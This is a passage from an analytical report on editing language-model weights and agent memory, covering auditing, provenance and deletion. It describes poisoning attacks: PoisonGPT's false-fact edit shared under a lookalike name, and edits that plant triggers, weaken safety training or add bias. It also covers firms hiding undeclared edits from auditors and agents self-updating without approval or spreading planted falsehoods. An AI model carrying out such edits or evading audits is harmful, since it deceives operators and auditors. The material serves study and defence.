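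The auditor may not know whether the matrix contains an edit. To check for one, the researchers deleted up to 15 of the matrix's largest pieces, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36, a gap that may be too small to show whether any one matrix was edited.

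### Reading a weight change in plain language

Ideally, an auditor would get a sentence describing what had changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train models to provide one. They make thousands of fine-tuned versions of a base model, each with a known difference. They then train a single adapter that can be added to any of these versions to make it answer a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" The adapter should also work on versions that were not used to train it.

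In one test, each version of the model brought up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. An AI judge scored descriptions of the topic from 1 to 5. With Qwen3 4B, the adapter averaged 4.76 on 100 new versions. Asking the model directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. In a second test, closer to a knowledge edit, each version had learned about one invented event from 100 news stories, and the adapter scored 4.22 for producing the headline.

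But each adapter could describe only the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning what triggers it. All these changes came from fine-tuning, so the results don't establish that an adapter would detect a ROME edit to one fact.

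An adapter that has learned to name one topic may also mention the Apple edit and leave out Larkmoor. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that Goel and colleagues' method was fragile when the fine-tuning settings changed, and that its adapter soon memorised the training models. They instead average the weights of two fine-tuned models and train the adapter to describe both changes at once, which might help here. This raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on AuditBench, a set of models trained to conceal what they have learned. But the technique was meant to improve descriptions of single changes, so an auditor would still need to test it on two unrelated edits, one of them declared.

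Two other papers examine the weights more directly, though their methods were built for fine-tuned models. *LoRAcles* presents language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, with the best results so far on AuditBench. *Watch the Weights* monitors fine-tuned models through their weights, so the auditor doesn't need data resembling the unknown training set.

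An auditor could give a model's weights to a leading AI model, but results have been mixed. In 2026, researchers at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, and it named all four games, though each network was far smaller than a single edited matrix in GPT-J. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to pick out a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M from the weights alone, but with a tool for analysing attention it succeeded on all three pairs of models it was given. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on the weights of small image classifiers but often misjudged what they were for. It mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for ones trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of animals and vehicles.

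Computation may help such an auditor more than access to the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that the MIT researchers relied on code and repeated evaluation when they edited larger language models. Its own study design compares two groups of AI auditors with calculators, one given the weights of a small clinical network and the other given only the network's predictions. Audits of edited language models would need the same comparison, because an auditor could describe an edit correctly by testing the model without using its weights.

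### With answers through an interface only

Most outsiders can only ask the agent questions. Auditors can test whether the Apple edit works this way if they write the questions themselves, since the firm could have tuned the edit to the questions in its own record. But they can't tell whether the model that answers is the one that writes the letters, because the firm could connect them to a clean copy. Comparing the answers with those of a reference copy wouldn't help much, because a well-contained edit changes almost nothing except answers about its subject.

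For the same reason, random questions are unlikely to reveal the Larkmoor edit. If the auditor drew 1,000 questions from a million that the agent might face, the chance of including the one about Larkmoor's safety rating would be 0.1%. The odds of detecting the edit would be a little better if it also changed answers about similar companies, and far better if the auditor asked about every company in which the firm owns a stake.

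Some interfaces also return the probabilities behind each answer. The detector in *Has this Fact been Edited?* used only these probabilities and had an F1 of 89% to 96% for ROME and 65% to 87% for the other three editors. Sun and colleagues have a weaker version of their method for auditors who can also query the unedited model. It compares the two models' output scores for each candidate subject, and it found 70% to 98% of the edited subjects in batches of 10 and 43% to 96% in batches of 100. Because there are only two edits, Larkmoor would have a good chance of standing out if it was among the candidates.

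### What hashes, signatures and proofs add

An auditor can identify a weights file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the edit record contains the hashes of the weights before and after the edit, anyone with a copy of either version can check that it matches the record. A digital signature on the hash also shows who vouched for the file. OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes every file in an AI model and signs the list of hashes.

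The model with the Larkmoor edit would pass all these checks, because the firm would hash and sign the weights with both edits in them. An auditor who never receives the file also cannot use a hash to identify the model behind an interface.

Signed hashes would still improve on current practice. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, object that model-sharing platforms let people upload modified models without verifying the claimed changes. A model advertised as better at summarising news may be better at it but also contain false facts that somebody edited in. They call for checks that a published model results solely from the stated procedure. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare which editor they used and which facts they changed. The firm could earn that badge by declaring the Apple edit without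 mentioning Larkmoor.

A cryptographic proof of computation could in principle expose the omission without revealing the weights. The firm would publish hashes of the old and new weights, along with a proof that running ROME on the old weights with the Apple request produces exactly the new ones. If the new weights also contained the Larkmoor edit, the firm couldn't produce a valid proof. The proof would have to cover ROME's search for the new value as well as the final formula. Otherwise, the firm could pick a value that also changed a second fact about Apple.

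Such proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. ROME's search takes about 20 steps, each of which runs the model forwards and backwards. If proving a step took three times as long as proving one run, proving a single edit would take about 15 hours, and proving 1,000 edits would take about 20 months on the same hardware. Newer systems may be faster. To cover an interface as well, the firm would have to prove that each answer came from the model with the published hash.

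Even a valid proof would not show how the edited model behaves. Yang and colleagues could have proved every step of their edit about Elon Musk and Twitter, and it would still have wrecked GPT-J.

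## Can editing corrupt an agent, or correct its conduct?

The firm in the last example hid an edit from its auditor, but someone could also hide one from the firm by editing a model before the firm downloads it. In a position paper, Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge editing suits this kind of attack because the software is free and easy to use, an edit takes little compute and usually works, and hardly anyone would notice it. In their comparison, most editors need only one example to change a fact, whereas fine-tuning with adapters needs hundreds. Once someone has trained its second network, MEND can change ten facts in a model with seven billion parameters in under seven seconds, while MEMIT takes almost three minutes.

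Attackers and honest operators both want edits that are effective, lasting and contained, so the weaknesses of editing also hinder attacks. But an attacker can try many false facts and release the model only when one works well, whereas an operator has to get a particular correction right. An attacker who needs only one edit is also little affected by the damage that builds up over hundreds of them.

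### A false fact in a shared model

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), an early demonstration from the security company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, under a name one letter different from that of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI. The edited and original models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security revealed what the model was.

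The demonstration showed that a platform would host an edited model under a misleading name, and that a standard benchmark could miss the edit. It was weaker evidence that the edit had no side effects. The benchmark tested how the model handled toxic language, which nobody would expect a false claim about the moon landing to change. Huynh and Hardouin report no scores for related facts, such as what Neil Armstrong is known for. They were also promoting a tool for certifying where models come from, which gave them an interest in making the threat look serious. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact" because the model wasn't very powerful.

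A false fact could do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent may act on it without showing it to anyone. A student who reads in a chatbot's answer that Gagarin walked on the moon can look it up, but an agent that orders parts may rely on a false safety rating for Larkmoor that no person ever sees.

Youssef and colleagues collect other examples of misuse, in which researchers used editing to plant hidden triggers, weaken safety training and add bias. In one experiment, editing a single gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 also increased its bias in most other categories. In another, edited agents passed false claims to unedited ones in conversation, and the claims lasted longer when the unedited agents saved their chat histories and consulted them later. The researchers had also trained the edited agents to be more persuasive, so editing wasn't the only cause. Still, restoring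 an edited agent's weights might come too late, because other agents could already have saved the false claim.

### What does editing add to other attacks?

In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that editing introduces no new kind of risk because unedited models already contain biases, backdoors and falsehoods. They reply that an edit can be more targeted than these existing flaws, and that many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, which a single edit may not produce.

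A sceptic could add that anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them, and that anyone who can't may still be able to manipulate the prompt. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare comparison of all three routes. It tested whether ROME, a constrained form of fine-tuning and prompt instructions could make models behave less ethically, and also more ethically. ROME and fine-tuning were both highly effective, and neither did much measurable damage to the model's other abilities. The fine-tuning on invented documents that Slocum and colleagues tested was also cheap, and it implanted false facts more deeply than AlphaEdit did. Removing every knowledge editor would therefore make a determined attacker's work only somewhat more expensive.

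An attacker gains more by changing an agent's weights than by manipulating its prompt, because the change affects every session and doesn't appear in the prompt log. Safety training can also lead a model to refuse a malicious instruction, but not a change to its weights. But to change the weights, the attacker needs access to them or a victim who will download the altered version. A malicious prompt can reach an agent through any web page or email it reads, even if the model's weights are secret. Youssef and colleagues point out that an employee with access could edit secret weights too.

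### Can an edit make an agent behave better?

Editing might also make an agent better. Huang and colleagues adapt the triple for this purpose. The subject becomes a situation, the relation is how the agent behaves in it, and the object is an action. For example, when a student discusses a group project with the other members, the good action is to give them credit for their work, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part. An edit can replace either action with the other. In a second type of edit, the subject is an action and the object is a moral verdict on it.

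The researchers assembled 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas with no obvious answer. Their charts show weight edits to five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also tested 20 proprietary models, but they couldn't change those weights, so they put instructions in the prompt instead. The paper calls this editing too, although it is prompting.

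On the five open models, ROME and fine-tuning were effective at steering behaviour towards both good and bad conduct, while prompting gave mixed results. The paper shows these success rates in bar charts without exact values. On the proprietary models, instructions to behave well worked much better than instructions to behave badly. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 resisted the bad instructions more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. Newer models have since replaced all of these proprietary models.

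Huang and colleagues do give exact figures for side effects. These are the accuracy scores for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five edits of each kind:

| | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Does one sentence follow from another? (NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| ROME, malicious | 61.8% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
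| ROME, benevolent | 61.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning, malicious | 61.2% | 33.2% | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning, benevolent | 61.4% | 32.7% | 99.6% | 85.1% |

No score changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. An auditor who ran only these tests couldn't tell a model edited to do harm from one edited to do good, or either from the original.

However, two of the columns are poor evidence. A mathematics score of 99.6% is implausibly high for a model of this size that has to answer without showing its working. The BoolQ score of 62% is about what a model would get on the full set by always answering "yes", so the model had little ability for an edit to damage. The other two columns support the claim that the edits were hard to notice, at least in one model.

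### How far does the change spread?

The researchers next made a single edit and measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in a whole dataset for which it gave the ethical answer. One malicious edit could lower accuracy across many unedited scenarios. ROME and fine-tuning generally had larger effects than prompting. Answers about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and answers about duties were harder.

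Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that editing can shift an agent's "global moral alignment". But they define a successful edit as one that leaves the model's behavior unchanged on every input outside the edited set, so the wider shift is a failure to contain the edit. If a firm edited its agent to be more candid about delays and the edit affected other situations, the firm would need to check what had changed in each of them before welcoming the wider effect.

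The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The datasets contain equal numbers of right and wrong actions, so a model that started calling every action acceptable would score about 50% without having acquired bad values. Only a score well below 50% would suggest that it now systematically prefers the wrong answer. The edited models probably did not start giving the same answer to every true-or-false question, since they still answered about 85% of the NLI questions correctly, and those also require "true" or "false". But an edit could still have made them tend to give the same answer to moral questions.

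The paper's main charts of this wider effect all show malicious edits. There is much less evidence that one good edit improves a model's behavior in general. Improving an agent's behavior may well be harder than corrupting it, because an agent behaves well only if it gets many different situations right, and a single crude change can make it get many of them wrong.

### From facts to dispositions

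Success in editing facts doesn't show that editing can set an agent's goals or dispositions. A short answer can fully express a fact such as who runs Apple, and a tester can list rewordings of the question. A disposition such as honesty is a pattern of behavior across more situations than anyone can list, and the right action varies among them. In one illustration from Huang and colleagues, a soldier is ordered to attack a sniper near civilians. The edit replaces "I throw a grenade" with "I neutralize the threat without endangering innocent lives". The new answer describes a good outcome but no action that would achieve it.

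The experiments also measured mostly what a model says about conduct. The question in the group project test is, "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" A model that gives the modest answer might still claim all the credit when an agent built on it writes the project report. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only with text and leave more complex or physical settings to future research. The same gap exists for facts, since an edited model may write the new answer but not choose it from a list, and there is no reason to expect a smaller gap for conduct. To learn about the edited agent's goals, a tester would have to give it real tasks in which misbehaving would benefit it and nobody appears to be watching.

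So editing can disturb an agent's conduct, but nobody has shown that it can install a chosen disposition. Firms therefore have better evidence that editing could corrupt an agent than that it could correct one. A narrow behavioural edit might still be useful if the firm tested it on the task where the behaviour matters and made no claims about other tasks.

Edits to conduct also lack a source to check them against, whereas the approver of the Apple edit can read Apple's announcement. In another scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the dataset lists refusing as the good action. Many people would agree and many would disagree, so an edit based on that label would be a decision about values, even if its record looked exactly like that of a factual correction.

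### Agents that write their own updates

Some researchers want agents to decide for themselves what to write into their weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes training material about it, called a "self-edit". The self-edit consists of implications of the passage, which can include inferences as well as restatements. The model then trains an adapter on the self-edit and answers questions without seeing the passage. In a separate training phase, the researchers reward self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

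Qwen2.5 7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passages and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. With self-edits it scored 39.7%. After the reward phase it scored 47.0%, slightly more than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when SEAL learned one passage after another, it gradually did worse on the earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues imagine agents that write a self-edit after an interaction and update their own weights.

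TMEM, the system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, already does something similar during a task. The agent trains on question-and-answer pairs that can cover plans, preferences and lessons as well as facts. After each update, it continues with an empty working context and no text memory. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chat histories, TMEM with Qwen3 8B scored 41.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 31.7 for the better of two systems that keep their memory in text. On another test with the smaller Qwen3 4B, the two best scores were almost identical, at about 25.7.

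TMEM's updates hardly meet the condition that a correction should be deliberate. The system changes its weights because the session has become long, and the agent picks the facts without giving reasons. An operator could easily record these updates by saving each question-and-answer pair along with the resulting weights, but that wouldn't make them deliberate, because nobody would have had a chance to refuse them beforehand.

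The agent selects some facts and leaves others out, and a firm might authorise it to do so, but its training makes it hard to call that choice deliberate. SEAL's reward depends on answering questions about the passage, and TMEM's on completing the task, so both teach the model to write useful material, whether or not the passage or session is true. SEAL's test questions do at least come from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions for text that comes without them, but it would then produce both the training material and the test of it.

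### What should a changed memory carry with it?

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, separate whether an update looks useful from whether the agent has permission to make it, two judgements that SEAL and TMEM treat as one. In their model, an agent proposes possible updates, scores them for usefulness, checks the evidence that each is safe and authorised, and may decide to make none. Success in one task can justify keeping a note about that task, but it doesn't authorise turning the note into a general rule.

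Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers, set four requirements for an update that gives a piece of information a more lasting or more powerful role. Someone must have authorised the new role, limits on the information's use must still hold in the new setting, the agent must not have discarded evidence against the information, and it must remain possible to trace what came from which source. When an agent modifies something it has stored, the change should preserve the information's origin, sensitivity and scope, and a way to roll the change back. A model update should also have a record of which task requested it and who authorised it. These requirements are partly Chen and colleagues' own proposals, and they found little evidence about whether repairs hold once an agent resumes learning.

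One of the paper's examples is close to the Apple case. A user prefers automatic reminders and later asks to pause them during a trip. The agent should keep the old preference as history and apply the new one for the dates of the trip. A ROME edit can't do this, because the subject-relation-object triple it uses has no field for dates.

Storing information in weights also conflicts with a more basic part of Chen and colleagues' scheme. They hold that permission to store information isn't permission to act on it, so an agent should check again when the information is about to affect a decision. With a text note, a program can make that check before the note enters the prompt. A fact in ordinary weights takes part in every answer, so storing it also activates it, with no chance to check in between. Editors with a separate trigger for each correction, such as ALOE, would allow such a check.

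### Who may authorise an edit?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, treats authority as a separate property of everything they store and defines it as whatever permits a stored item to influence an action. The survey points out that a memory can have perfect recall and still be unsafe if it lacks such permission, a known origin or a way to repair its effects.

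For weight edits, this suggests that whoever authorises a change should have authority over everyone it affects. A client may decide how the agent addresses them, but an edit to shared weights could also change the agent's letters to all other clients.

Who should approve an edit also depends on what it changes. An employee who follows company news can confirm that Ternus runs Apple, but someone responsible for the firm's conduct should decide how frankly the agent discusses a late delivery. The agent can propose either change, but approving its own proposals adds no independent check.

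Developers might one day enforce such permissions in the model itself. Youssef and colleagues call for models that only the holder of a private key can edit without damaging their general abilities. They concede that such models may be hard to build. Even if they worked, the key holder could still write a falsehood into them.

### A perfectly logged mistake

An authorized edit can still rest on an unreliable source. Suppose that in May the firm receives a forged press release saying that Apple has brought the handover forward to 1 June. An employee files an edit request with the release attached, and an authorized manager approves it. On 1 June the operator runs ROME and stores $\Delta W$. The edited model names Ternus when it answers direct or reworded questions and when it drafts letters, and its answers about other companies stay the same. An outside auditor reruns the editor and gets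 the same matrix.

The edit passes every test, but the agent writes to the wrong man until the end of August. The tests check only whether the model matches the request, and they can't reveal the mistake because their expected answers come from the same forged release. A better editing method would only make the agent apply the false date more consistently. Checking the date on Apple's own website before the edit would have helped.

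An agent that updates itself could make the same mistake with no employee or manager involved. TMEM's prompt requires the session to support each answer directly, and a forged email in the session satisfies that rule. The required format has one field for the question and one for the answer, so the agent can easily drop the words "according to an email from an unknown sender". Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, that tests for this loss by changing only the authority of a claim's source. A client who misremembers the date could have the same effect as a forged email.

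Removing the false source may not be enough. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents imitated harmful skills that researchers had planted in their libraries, then stored the imitations as new skills. After the researchers removed the eight originals, agents running Qwen3 were still writing and storing such skills in 68% of tasks in the fifth round, while two other models returned to normal at once. Those skills were files that an operator could find and delete. If the letter-writing agent had trained on the forged email, deleting the email would not change the weights, and the archive would already contain the agent's own letters to Ternus, which would appear to support the next update.

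## Is it better to keep an agent's memory in text?

If the letter-writing agent had kept the forged handover date in a text note, an employee could have read the note, traced it to the press release and restored the previous version. Most agents already keep memories in text, so a text record is the main alternative to a weight edit. The two compare as follows on the seven conditions:

| Condition | Correcting a text record | Editing the weights |
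|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Yes, if a person approves the change, though many agents write their own notes | Yes, if a person approves the request |
| Recorded | Anyone can compare the old and new versions | The log is readable, but the change itself is a matrix |
| Effective | Only if the agent retrieves the record and the model follows it | Needs no retrieval, but often fails outside simple questions |
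| Lasting | Survives a change of model, but searches may stop finding it | Later edits or training can erase it |
| Contained | Affects only the steps that retrieve it, where the model may misapply it | Can affect any answer |
| Reversible | The operator restores the previous version | Exact only with the old weights or a full replay |
| Verifiable by an outsider | An auditor can read the record, but still has to test the agent | An auditor needs both sets of weights, and still has to test the agent |

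Text has the advantage in most rows, but only if somebody manages it well. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an agent can gradually distort a fact by summarising it repeatedly. They call for consistency checks before anything enters long-term memory.

### Updates as transactions

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Transactions protect false notes as much as true ones. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on content, using a program that runs outside the language model.

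The program first checks each proposed note against its source. The note must cite a passage that occurs in the source, and every word of the new value must appear in that passage in the same order. In a test on material from 12 held-out items, this rule accepted all 60 genuine notes and rejected all 179 corrupted ones. The best alternative accepted 49 of the corrupted notes.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers corrupted the notes in ways the rule was written to catch: they inserted negations, substituted words from outside the source and changed the word order. The rule doesn't catch missing words. If a news article reported that Ternus "will not take over before 1 September", a note with the value "will take over before 1 September" would pass.

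When two notes conflict, MemTxn gives the model only the later one. Cui and colleagues tested this on FactConsolidation, a benchmark that always counts the latest statement as correct. With GPT-5.4, MemTxn scored 49.3 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers, compared with 32.3 for ordinary retrieval by similarity. It scored 84.0 on questions about a single fact but only 14.7 on questions that combine several facts. Outside the benchmark, the latest statement can be wrong. For example, MemTxn would have replaced the true date from April with the one in the forged press release of May.

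MemTxn also saves a list of the current version of every fact before an update and restores the whole list if the update goes wrong. The researchers injected four kinds of fault into memories built from 68 conversation histories, then closed and reopened the database to make sure the damage had reached the disk. MemTxn restored the earlier state in all 272 runs. For two of the fault types, a simpler method that restored only one record failed in all 136 runs, because a single update can change several linked records.

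Cui and colleagues don't guarantee that a source is true, or that recovery works after repeated faults, simultaneous updates or the loss of a disk. Recovery also can't start until something else detects the fault.

### Revising beliefs by rule

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial system from Park's own company that stores memories as linked records. Nobody can overwrite a revision of a record. To correct its record of who runs Apple, the agent adds a revision that names Ternus, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves a "current" tag to it. Ordinary searches then skip the old revision, but an auditor can still retrieve it. The operator can undo the correction by moving the tag back, without affecting later corrections to other records.

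Other links show which conclusions depended on a record, so the firm could look for plans that assumed the wrong chief executive. This works only if the agent created those links. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that covers Kumiho, treats it as an open question whether changes to a record propagate reliably along such links.

Park bases Kumiho's design on postulates about belief revision from 1985 and argues that it satisfies five of the basic ones. Success, for instance, requires a new belief to be in the memory after the revision. Consistency requires the revised memory to be consistent if the new belief is consistent in itself.

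A memory can be consistent under Kumiho's logic and still list an outdated fact as current. The logic treats different triples as independent, so (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) and (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus) don't contradict each other. If the agent files Ternus's appointment as a separate record, both names stay current. To prevent this, the agent has to recognise that the new fact replaces the old one.

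Park also claims that Kumiho satisfies two postulates about withdrawing a belief, which forbid the memory from losing anything unrelated to that belief. The published proofs fail when a record contains several beliefs. If one record gives both Apple's chief executive and its address, withdrawing the belief about the chief executive also hides the address, although the address is no evidence for who runs the company. Storing one belief per record, which Kumiho allows, avoids this problem.

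All 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates passed, but they only check whether the software follows its rules, not whether an agent acts on the result. In a separate test, LoCoMo-Plus, each of the 401 questions depends on an earlier remark that doesn't resemble it. Kumiho with GPT-4o scored 93.3%, and the benchmark's developers got a result in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. In about 21 of the 27 failures Park counted, the system retrieved the right memory but the model still answered wrongly.

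### When the weights contradict the note

A better database can't fix that last kind of failure. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on memory and belief revision in agents, distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour. A text note can be correct, current and in the prompt while the old fact in the weights still determines the answer.

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, measured how often this happens in five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They put a note with a new fact in the prompt and asked about it in different words. They also asked about other subjects with the same note in view. For example, a model that has read a note about Apple's chief executive might give the same name for another company. These are the results for 300 CounterFact facts:

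| Model | Repeats the old fact despite the note | Applies the note to the wrong subject | Same, with a weight edit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 9.3% | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 20.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.9% | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

The first column of results covers only questions to which the model gave the old answer when it had no note. For Llama, these were 231 of the 600 questions, so 46.3% is not its error rate on all 600. The other two columns cover questions that the model answered correctly without a note, and it gave the note's answer to fewer than 1% of these when it had no note.

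All the new facts were invented, so doubting them could be reasonable. But a true change of chief executive is hard to distinguish from an invented one if the model's training ended before the announcement. Larger models also don't always do better, since Gemma did worse than the smaller Qwen3 14B in the first two columns.

Combining a note with a weight edit made the second problem worse in four of the five models. The edit alone rarely caused the problem in Qwen3 8B, which gave the new answer to 2.8% of all the questions about other subjects with only the edit, 39.2% with only the note and 52.7% with both.

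On this test, a single edit scored better overall than a note (0.893 against 0.811 for Qwen3 8B), mainly because the note interfered with unrelated questions. The comparison favours the edit, because the note stayed in the prompt even when it was irrelevant and the model had only one edit at a time. But interference remained when Zhao and Wu gave the model a library of 300 notes and an ordinary keyword search. The model kept only 65% of the unrelated answers it had got right without notes.

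A third problem is that Qwen3 8B gave the outdated value in 53% of its answers about revised facts when both versions stayed in the library. MemTxn and Kumiho are built to prevent this by hiding the old version, but they can't hide a fact that is in the weights.

Whether a model uses a correction can depend on how the correction is worded. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) studied a related conflict, in which Llama 3.1 8B answers from a saved internal state of documents it has already read. When those documents were out of date, the model used a correction in the prompt for only about a third of the questions that required two facts. When the correction named the question it applied to, the model used it for more than nine tenths of those questions. But the model adopted false values almost as readily when they named the question, so an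 attacker could use the same wording to plant false information.

### A note, an edit and a switch

Zhao and Wu's own system, TASK, stores a text note, a ROME-style edit and two steering vectors for each memory. The note holds the content, and the edit, which TASK keeps apart from the model's weights, supplies an address. The vectors shift the model's internal state while it answers, pushing it towards using the note or ignoring it.

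The address reuses part of ROME's formula. With $k_*$ for Apple's key, $C$ for the key covariance and $k_t(x)$ for the key at token $t$ of a question $x$, the match is

$$r(x) = \max_t \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_t(x)}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Each memory's threshold lies halfway between its lowest score on prompts about the right subject and its highest score on similar prompts about other subjects. Apple's own key scores exactly 1, and in the two-dimensional example with $C$ as the identity, the similar company's key scores 0.8, so the threshold would be 0.9. If a question's score reaches the threshold, TASK shows the note, loads the edit and adds the vector that favours the note. If not, it leaves out both and adds the vector that favours the model's own answer.

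With both the note and steering, each of the five models repeated the old fact in at most 1.5% of cases on each of two datasets. On CounterFact, they applied the note to the wrong subject in 1.2% to 7.4% of cases. With steering but no note, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer to only 1.7% of the questions, so the steering vectors don't appear to contain the facts themselves.

For single facts, the edit's weight change lowered the overall CounterFact score in four models and made no real difference in the fifth. The useful part of the edit was its address. Using the address to filter search results in the library of 300 notes raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.78 to 0.90, without steering or changing the weights.

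The weight change did help with questions that take several steps. On 600 questions from MQuAKE, Qwen3 8B answered 69.0% correctly with notes, 5.5% with edits alone and 76.5% with the full system, a gain of 7.5 points over notes. The gain was 33.8 points for Llama and 36.0 for Phi-4, but only 1.2 for Qwen3 14B, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Ren and colleagues found that a long sequence of AlphaEdit edits made a model worse at reasoning from its notes. With TASK, edits don't accumulate in the weights, which may explain the different result.

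Zhao and Wu present TASK as a working example of the division of labour that Chavira Juárez and colleagues proposed. It helps an auditor by keeping the content readable and letting the operator unload an edit to restore exactly the original weights. But each correction also has an edit, two vectors and a threshold, none of which a person can read, and the operator has to retire them together with the note. When the researchers left old and new versions active in Llama, adding steering lowered its accuracy on revised facts by 28.7 points because both sets of vectors acted at once.

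The address also identifies a subject more reliably than a specific fact about it. In a library with several facts about each subject, the models mixed up those facts in about 10% of answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from question answering. In a test with simulated apps, the 8-billion-parameter agent almost never finished a task, with or without TASK. A firm would also need to check its sources more carefully, because a model that follows notes more reliably will also follow false ones.

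### What remains after deletion

Text is easier to delete than a fact in the weights, but deleting a record often leaves its content in other places. Ding and colleagues found that memory systems usually remove or downgrade one copy, while summaries and search indexes made from it remain.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether a deleted secret could survive in an agent's summary. They gave an agent an invented secret, let the system build a summary, deleted the original record and asked for the secret once. Qwen2.5 7B revealed it in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another, while matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The leak is hardly surprising, because the summary repeated its sources word for word. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the record stopped the leak completely, but the researchers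 knew exactly which summary came from which record, and an ordinary agent may not have that information.

Even a complete account isn't enough if other records imply the secret. One might name a firm, another its owner and a third the owner's spouse. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations and surrounded them with indirect evidence of this kind. The researchers then deleted each message that stated a secret, along with everything derived from it. Models given the surviving evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a language model lowered this to 39% to 76%. The agents' own searches often missed the evidence, so an auditor who only questioned the agent would have underestimated how much was left.

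Encryption can deal with the copies. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key of one message makes all its descendants unreadable, including those in backups. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets. With this method the attacker recovered none. (The researchers also found that mem0, a popular memory system, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table.)

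This also deletes memories unrelated to the forgotten messages. If a fraction $p$ of messages is forgotten and the model had $f$ messages in context when it wrote a memory, that memory survives with probability of about $(1-p)^f$. Forgetting 1% of messages therefore deletes about 4% of memories written with four messages in context, but 73% of those written with 130. The measured losses were 3.8% with four-message windows and 73.0% with summaries of whole sessions.

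None of these methods reaches the weights of an agent that, like TMEM, trains on its own sessions.

### Records as the authoritative copy

In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that readable records remain authoritative and that an operator regenerate any copy in the weights from them. Each record would hold the content, its form, the conditions under which it is true, its origin and its status, such as observed or inferred. The record for Apple could state that Ternus is chief executive from 1 September 2026 and cite the company's announcement, which a triple can't do.

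Most combined systems leave open which copy counts when two of them conflict, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the unresolved choices. The proposal settles it by treating the record as correct. If the record lists Ternus and the model outputs Cook, the model has failed a test.

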